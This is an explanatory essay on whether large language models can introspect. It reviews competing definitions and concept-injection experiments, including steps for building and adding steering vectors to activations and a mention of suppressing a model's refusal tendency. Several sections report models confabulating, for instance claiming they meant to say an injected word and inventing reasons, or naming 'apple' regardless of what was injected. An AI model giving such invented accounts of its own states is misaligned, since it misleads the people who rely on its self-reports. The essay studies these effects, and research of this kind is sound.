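Researchers disagree about which of these abilities count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose calling a model's self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

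Comșa and Shanahan apply this to two examples from Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times, which it can't do. They conclude that Gemini was imitating how human writers talk about their work rather than introspecting.

In the second example, Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and judged from it whether its temperature (the randomness of its word choice) was high or low. At a low temperature it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "low". At a high one it wrote about stampeding hordes and "love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high". The temperature affected the style of the sentence, and Gemini correctly inferred the temperature from that style. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection. Gemini had to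 interpret its own words, but they accept that because on some accounts people learn about their own minds in much the same way.

Song and colleagues object that this is no better than the sleeping man who learns from a thermometer that he has a fever. They require a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with equal or less computation and no special knowledge of the situation. Their practical reason is that we gain nothing by asking the model that wrote the sentence if another model can judge the sampling temperature from it just as well.

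In *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, Binder and colleagues give a third definition of introspection, as acquiring knowledge that comes from internal states and is neither contained in the training data nor derived from it. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* warns that a model might pass tests based on this definition in ways that look quite unlike introspection.

The accurate reports in Atkinson and colleagues' Macbeth experiment meet some definitions more clearly than others. They seem to satisfy Comșa and Shanahan's definition, since they are correct and the stored preferences help to cause them. They may not satisfy Binder and colleagues' definition, because Macbeth's weights can be derived from the choices in the training data. Nobody has shown that they satisfy Song and colleagues' definition either. The original models that Plunkett and colleagues used for comparison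 had never seen Macbeth's choices, but an outsider who had seen all 50 could estimate his weights with a simple calculation, as the researchers did from the models' choices.

In *Introspection in LLMs*, Ackerman proposes relying less on what models say. A model that couldn't introspect would probably still talk as if it could, because sentences like "I can't access my internal states" are rare in its training text. Ackerman instead gives models tasks that require them to use an internal state to choose an arbitrary action, as psychologists do with animals. For example, a model might have to hand a question to a teammate whenever it is unlikely to know the answer. Imitation is less useful in these tasks, but a model could still succeed by noticing that a question looks hard, so the comparison with an outsider is still necessary.

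The causal definition is too weak a test of self-knowledge. Suppose we ask Gemini, running at a high temperature, for a *crazy* sentence. The temperature helps to shape the sentence, and Gemini correctly says that its temperature is high. But Song and colleagues' results suggest that it would have said the same at a low temperature. Gemini would be like the tenant who relies on the circled rent in her old advertisement, although she circles the rent in nearly every advertisement.

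Song and colleagues' definition avoids this problem but makes introspection depend on what outsiders can do. Suppose a model reports its preferences accurately, and reading them from its activations takes an outsider far more computation than asking the model. If someone then invents a much more efficient way to read activations, the model no longer counts as introspecting, even though the model itself has not changed.

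## Do language models' reports change when their internal states are changed?

Fine-tuning gave the Macbeth models their preferences by changing their weights, which could separately have changed what they said about themselves. Researchers can instead leave the weights and the prompt alone and change a model's activations while it is answering. Since the text is the same with and without the change, a model whose report differs can't have worked out the difference by reading. (Nozick's conditions are about beliefs. These experiments measure only reports, and whether a model believes what it reports is a further question.)

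### How to inject a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this kind of test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To inject the concept of bread:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it replies.
2. Do the same with many other words, and subtract the average of those activations from the ones for bread. The difference is the concept vector for bread.
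3. Start a new conversation. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. While the model reads the question and writes its answer, keep adding the bread vector to its activations at the chosen layer.
5. On control trials, ask the same question and add nothing.

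If *h* is the model's activations at that layer, the injection replaces them with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*, where *v* = *a*(bread) − *a*(average)

and α sets the strength. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, (1, 2, 0), and the bread vector was (0.5, −1, 2). An injection with a strength of 2 would change the layer to (2, 0, 4). Real layers have thousands of numbers.

Researchers were already using such vectors to steer what models talk about. A model with a strong bread vector tends to bring up bread whether or not anyone asks about its thoughts. So if it says it is thinking about bread, that alone doesn't show that it has noticed anything.

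### Four criteria

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness when its description of an internal state meets four criteria:

1. **Accuracy:** the description is correct.
2. **Grounding:** it depends causally on the state.
3. **Internality:** this dependence doesn't run through what the model has already written. A model that notices it has mentioned bread in three sentences running doesn't meet this criterion.
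4. **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers something *about* the state, instead of just turning the state into words.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose we stimulate a model so that it is inclined to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about" and, because of the inclination, finishes with "love". The report is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model needn't have recognised anything about itself before it produced the word. Lindsey therefore asks whether the model *detects* an injected thought. An inclination to say "love" doesn't by itself lead to the answer "yes", so that answer requires some further step. Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

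### One injection in five

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. None of the released Claude models reported an injection in 100 control trials.

Opus 4.1 does well on sensitivity, because it almost never reports an injection that didn't happen, but badly on adherence, because it misses most of those that did. It raised no false alarms in a hundred trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Even at that rate, at least 85% of its successful reports wouldn't have occurred without the injection.

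The hit rate depends heavily on the vector and how the researcher injects it. The rate peaked when Lindsey injected the vector about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. In later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injection, or before reporting one. Very strong injections made the answers incoherent. The model was best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Vectors of random numbers had to be much stronger than concept vectors before the model detected any, and even then it detected only 9 out of 100.

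Lindsey also tested some less interesting explanations. Injections didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", which suggests they don't just make a model say "yes" to everything. To test whether the model claimed to detect a thought just so it could talk about the injected concept, such as bread, Lindsey told it that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still reported injections at about the same rate, 18% of 50 trials.

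The low false-alarm rate seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Models without that training often reported injections on control trials, and none did better than chance overall. The same training may make assistants too reluctant to report injections. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers suppressed the tendency of one of Google's Gemma models to refuse requests. The model's hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

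Even a successful reply may include invented details. With an "all caps" vector, Opus 4.1 correctly said that it noticed a thought related to loudness or shouting. It also called the thought "overly intense", and the experiment doesn't show whether that description came from its internal state or from what people usually write about intrusive thoughts.

### Did it mean to say "bread"?

Lindsey's third experiment resembles the card trick with the photographs. The researcher asks the model to read a sentence and say the first word that comes to mind, but writes an unrelated word, such as "bread", in place of its answer. When the researcher then asks whether it meant to say that, the model usually says it was an accident.

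The model could reach this verdict from the text alone, because "bread" is an odd reply in that conversation. To test whether it also uses its earlier activations, Lindsey added the bread vector to the activations *before* the word "bread", leaving the text unchanged. Opus 4.1 then often said it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the vector after the word, during the question about it, had no such effect. So the model's answer depends partly on something like a record of what it was about to say.

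This goes beyond Wu's experiment, where models could correct a false claim about their choice by reading the conversation. It is harder to say whether the new report is true. If the vector gave the model an inclination to say "bread", then perhaps the model did mean to say it, in the only sense in which a model means to say anything. If the vector only left a misleading trace, the model is more like Kent, who believes he was in an accident because a hypnotist told him so. In either case, the model's explanation of why bread came to mind is a confabulation, because the real cause was the researcher's intervention.

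### The same injection with a different prompt

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues changed the procedure so that the model couldn't be reacting to an ongoing injection. They injected a concept only during a conversation's first exchange, whose wording they had fixed in advance, then stopped the injection and asked the question. A language model stores some of its activations for earlier text and uses them when processing later text, so it could answer correctly only by using what the injection had left in those stored activations.

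Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is open-weight. They didn't collect its written answers but read off the probability it gave to "yes":

| What the prompt included | Probability of "yes" without an injection | With an injection |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the experiment | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| The same, and a document explaining how models might introspect | 0.8% | 39.9% |

With the first prompt, the model almost never answers "yes", and a "yes" would be only 1.5 times as likely after an injection as without one. With the document added, a "yes" is about 50 times as likely after an injection as without one.

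The full results, from 24 combinations of question and background text, do not clearly show that the document taught the model to introspect. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", Qwen did best after reading meaningless filler text of the same length as the document, with 84% accuracy where guessing would give 50%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the document on introspection lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. And when the researchers falsely told Qwen that they had fine-tuned its weights, it did about as well as when they correctly told it that they had altered its activations. It seems to have detected something and described it in whatever terms the prompt supplied.

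Qwen's answers also leave out much of what its layers contain. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues estimated what the model would say if it had to answer from an intermediate layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% a few layers before the end, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. This resembles the people who noticed that the experimenter had swapped their photograph but said nothing, though we can't question a layer as we can a person.

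### Models love apples

Lindsey's measure of success combines noticing an injection with naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, examined the two separately. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using a range of layers and injection strengths.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
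|---|---|---|
| False alarms on control trials | 0 out of 30 | 0 out of 50 |
| Reported an injection (worst to best layer) | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Named the right concept (worst to best layer) | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The injection percentages exclude incoherent answers, which were common with strong injections. Only the naming row is comparable to Lindsey's 20%. With so few control trials, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

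Qwen said "apple" in 3,542 of its 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected thought. Its other wrong guesses also tended to be pleasant, concrete words, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had some grasp of the thought's content, we would expect their mistakes to be near misses, such as "sea" for "oceans". Without an injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked simply to name a word. Lederman and Mahowald therefore conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then guess.

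But sometimes the models name the right concept, and this needs explaining too. Lederman and Mahowald think that the injection goes on pushing the model towards the concept until the word comes out. Three further experiments support this:

- **A hint.** They made it look as if the model had said the injected word, instead of "Ok", just before the question. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6% to 24%. The largest increase in its detection rate at any layer was 11 percentage points. There were still no false alarms, although a stray word like "Bread" in the conversation is itself rather odd.
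- **Stopping early.** When they stopped injecting before Qwen began its answer, it reported injections nearly as often as before. But with injections in the later layers, it mentioned the right concept much less often.
- **Timing.** Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's answer. Correct ones came later, after an average of 43 words at one layer.

A single reply can therefore combine a claim that depends on the model's state with one that doesn't. Suppose Qwen says, "I detect an injected thought, and it's about apples." It probably wouldn't have reported a thought if the researchers had injected nothing, but it probably would have said "apples" whichever concept they had injected. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may know that they prefer something but make up the reason.

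Condition 3 misses this if we apply it to the whole sentence. "Apple" wasn't among the 821 concepts, but suppose the researchers had injected it and Qwen had named it. The report would be true. If the easiest way for it to be false is for the researchers to inject nothing, it is also sensitive, because Qwen would then have said "no". Yet the apple part would be right only by luck. Topey's proposal for the man who guesses the number of stars and adds a remark about his shoelace works better here, because it tests each ingredient separately. If we keep an injection but change the concept to, say, "whale", Qwen still says "apple", so that ingredient fails.

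Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have some evidence that models carry information about the injected content. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a numbered list of nine concepts and read its choice from a layer near the end. With the best prompt, the model correctly picked "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but it never picked "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can have lasting effects without the model recognising them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

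### Hands, cows and other models

Lindsey's check for a general tendency to say "yes" used questions very different from the one about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald repeated that check with similar results, then tried questions closer to the original. They kept the same introduction, including the remark that half of the trials would be controls, and injected concepts as before, but asked Qwen whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands. At one layer, with the strongest injection, it said "yes" 29% of the time. They also asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, and it said "yes" 16% of the time. Without an injection, it always denied the claim about the cow.

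These rates were lower than Qwen's rate for the original question at the same layer, so the absurd answers don't explain all of its success. But they show that an injection makes the model more likely to agree with strange suggestions of this kind, which accounts for some of its hits.

In a harder comparison, the researchers injected concepts into Qwen while asking it whether another model had received an injection. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, but at many layers it reported an injection in that model as often as it had reported one in itself. Its "yes" answers at those layers are therefore weak evidence that it detects its own state.

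At some early layers, Qwen reported its own injections far more often than the other model's. Lederman and Mahowald first took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state, but then noticed that the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they wrote an equally long prompt about Qwen, it reported few injections at those layers too. With a short prompt about another model, the gap shrank but often didn't disappear. They are now less confident that Qwen has direct access, which seems right, since a few lines of text can change the result so much.

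*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) examined a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. According to the summary in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, some of the model's apparent success with yes-or-no questions came from a general shift towards answering "yes", but the shift didn't explain its success at a harder task involving ten sentences.

### Does it detect an injection or just something odd?

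Singh and colleagues raise a different problem with the trials in which a prompt told models that they were obsessed with some concept. In these trials, the models often reported an injection. One might reply that the researchers had offered them only two answers, an injection or nothing, and that "injection" was the closer one.

Singh and colleagues added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama 3.1 70B then did little better than chance and chose the injection too often. Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Neither model could reliably distinguish a change to its activations from a strange instruction, even though the instruction was in the prompt.

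How much this matters depends on which claim we are testing. "Something unusual is going on" is true both when a researcher injects a concept and when the prompt is bizarre, so a report of an injection in response to a bizarre prompt doesn't count against it. "Someone altered my activations" is false when only the prompt is bizarre, but the models often claim it anyway. They can tell an injection from an ordinary prompt but not from a bizarre one, just as Henry can tell a barn from an empty field but not from a façade. Outside the laboratory, people often send models strange prompts and hardly ever inject concepts, so most reports of an injection would probably be false alarms.

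Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models, since only Anthropic can alter their activations. They conclude that success in the original experiment doesn't establish introspection, but they don't claim that the models lack it.

### Labels that anyone could predict

In another kind of test, the researcher derives a label from a model's activations and asks the model to predict it. Li Ji-An and colleagues took sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", measured the model's activations along some direction for each one, and labelled the result high or low. They then showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. Success looked like introspection because the labels came from the model's own activations.

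Singh and colleagues found that a model could also predict the labels from the sentences. In one version, the direction separated wrong actions from innocent ones, so a model could do well just by judging the actions. In another, a simple classifier given only the model's initial encoding of the words, before any layer had processed them, predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. When Singh and colleagues replaced the direction with an arbitrary one, unrelated to right and wrong, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

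That last result is weaker evidence against introspection than it may seem. People can report a headache but not whether some arbitrary combination of neurons is active, and nobody concludes from this that people can't introspect. The more damaging finding is that the model didn't need to introspect to pass the original test.

The same thing happened with a test of conflicting beliefs. For example, a model has learned that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt gives it evidence for Rome. The researchers measured inside the model how strongly it still favoured Paris, sorted the measurements into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a classifier that was given only the words "France" and "Rome" and no information about the conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier used a simple cue, such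 as how common the words are.

### Why they want more than privileged access

An outsider who reads the same text can't tell whether a researcher has injected a concept, so a model that can tell has privileged access. It may well be introspecting by the definition Song and colleagues propose. Singh and colleagues think privileged access is necessary for introspection but far from enough.

Their argument starts from the fact that everything a language model does depends on its activations. When a model judges that a film review is negative, it uses an internal representation of the review's tone, but this isn't introspection, because the judgement is about the review. If a researcher injected the representation of "negative" and the model began calling cheerful reviews gloomy, its answers would depend on its internal state in a way that no outsider's answers could, but they would still be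 about the reviews. So a model's report can depend on an internal state without the model representing that state *as* its own.

Singh and colleagues say that introspection in the strong sense requires a second-order representation, which is a representation of another of the model's representations. They compare this to "reflection" in programming, where a program can use the values in a computer's memory and also get a description of those values, such as their types, and act on it. Their requirement is close to Lindsey's fourth criterion.

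Singh and colleagues' simple rule for spotting unusually large activations could pass any counterfactual test of the report alone, so no such test can settle whether a model meets this requirement. They want experiments in which first-order and second-order processes would lead to different reports, together with evidence about how the model produces its reports.

Singh and colleagues admit that this notion of introspection is demanding. If Carruthers is right that people know their own thoughts only by interpreting themselves, people have no special faculty for inspecting their thoughts either, and on that view introspection is much easier to attribute to a model. Singh and colleagues also say that a model that can't tell an injection from a strange prompt could still have second-order representations, because a system could represent the contents of its states without knowing where those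 contents came from. Similarly, Albritton's student, touched with an icicle, may have represented his sensation without knowing whether a razor had caused it.

### Gates and routers

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) looks for the kind of internal evidence that Singh and colleagues ask for. Its task is harder to pass with only a vague sense that something is wrong. The model is given ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must answer with the label of the affected word or "none". Only the first piece of its answer counts, so it can't use its earlier output as a clue.

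The researchers tested three small open-weight models with six sets of labels, such as digits, letters and shuffled digits. A model that picked one of the ten words at random would be right 10% of the time.

| | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the right word after an injection (average) | 54% | 44% | 66% |
| Said "none" when there was no injection (average) | 89% | 63% | 88% |
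| The same, with the worst set of labels | 73% | 13% | 50% |

Random vectors of the same size didn't produce this success. Neither did replacing one of the words in the list with the concept's name, so the models weren't just picking out a word that reminded them of the concept. But the hit rates overstate the models' ability, because the researchers used the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. The false-alarm rates are also much higher than Lindsey's. With shuffled digits, LLaMA reported an injection in 87% of the trials that had none.

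The study then traces how the models arrive at their answers, concentrating on attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. About thirty heads in the middle layers, which the researchers call gate heads, mainly affect *whether* a model reports an injection. One or two in a later layer, which they call router heads, mainly affect *which* word it names.

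To separate the two, the researchers copied the two groups' outputs from different trials. If, for example, the gate heads' output came from an injection at the third word and the router heads' output from an injection at the seventh, the models named the seventh word about 40% of the time and the third less than 5% of the time. If the gate heads' output came from a trial with no injection, the models mostly said "none", even when the router heads' output contained the injection's location.

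The study argues, against Singh and colleagues, that detecting an anomaly *is* introspection if the report is grounded and internal and doesn't simply translate the change into an answer. It gives good evidence that the reports were grounded and internal, since they changed when the researchers changed the models' activations, and the models had written nothing from which to infer the change. As for the third condition, the gate heads seem to add a step between a change and the report of it. But this step could work like the threshold in Singh and colleagues' simple rule, triggered when the activations are unusual in certain ways. Showing that the gate heads represent something about the model's own states would also require showing that they respond differently to an unusual state and an unusual text. The study's control with the concept's name doesn't show this, since one more ordinary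 word in a list of ten may not be unusual.

### A year of replications

Shiller repeated many of these experiments on a wide range of models in *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller tested how far explanations that don't involve introspection could account for the models' answers, and how the answers depend on the models' tendency to deny having mental states. Shiller concluded that such factors can explain much of what looks like introspection in open-weight models and generally weaken the case for it.

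Shiller adds that the most promising candidates belong to companies that don't let outsiders alter their models' activations, and reasonably thinks it is now up to researchers inside those companies to show that their models are different. Lindsey found fewer signs of a general tendency to say "yes" in Claude than Lederman and Mahowald found in Qwen, but Lindsey's control questions were also easier. Anthropic could test Claude with Lederman and Mahowald's harder control questions, such as the one about the cow.

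Anthropic has also studied which internal representations a model can put into words. In July 2026 it published a paper on what it calls the "J-space". *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) explains Anthropic's claim that patterns in part of Claude's internal computation are analogous to one prominent model of conscious thought. Bergmann says the many readers who took this as a claim that Claude is conscious misread it. A model might report reliably on the states it can put into words and have to guess about the rest. We would then need a separate false-alarm rate for each kind of state, and success with injected words would be little evidence that a model can report how it adds 36 and 59.

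### When the question changes the state

Researchers running an injection experiment tell the model what to look for, and their wording can produce a "yes" without any injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues put a poetic text about salience and attention in the prompt, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave "yes" a probability of 47% before they had injected anything. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, and it said "yes" in 20% of control trials.

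Asking a model about a state can also change that state. Lindsey told models to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while *not* thinking about aquariums. The concept was stronger in their activations under the first instruction, but it was still above its normal level under the second. So asking a model whether it is thinking about aquariums may make "yes" the correct answer. The *Don't Ask* experiments found a similar effect with emotion-like states.

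Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' procedure partly avoids the problem. A model's stored activations for earlier text don't change when it reads something new, so a question can't disturb them. The question can still affect how the model interprets those activations, and their 24 prompts show how large that effect can be. The procedure also doesn't help if we want to know what state the model is in *now*, because the model has to read the question before it can answer.
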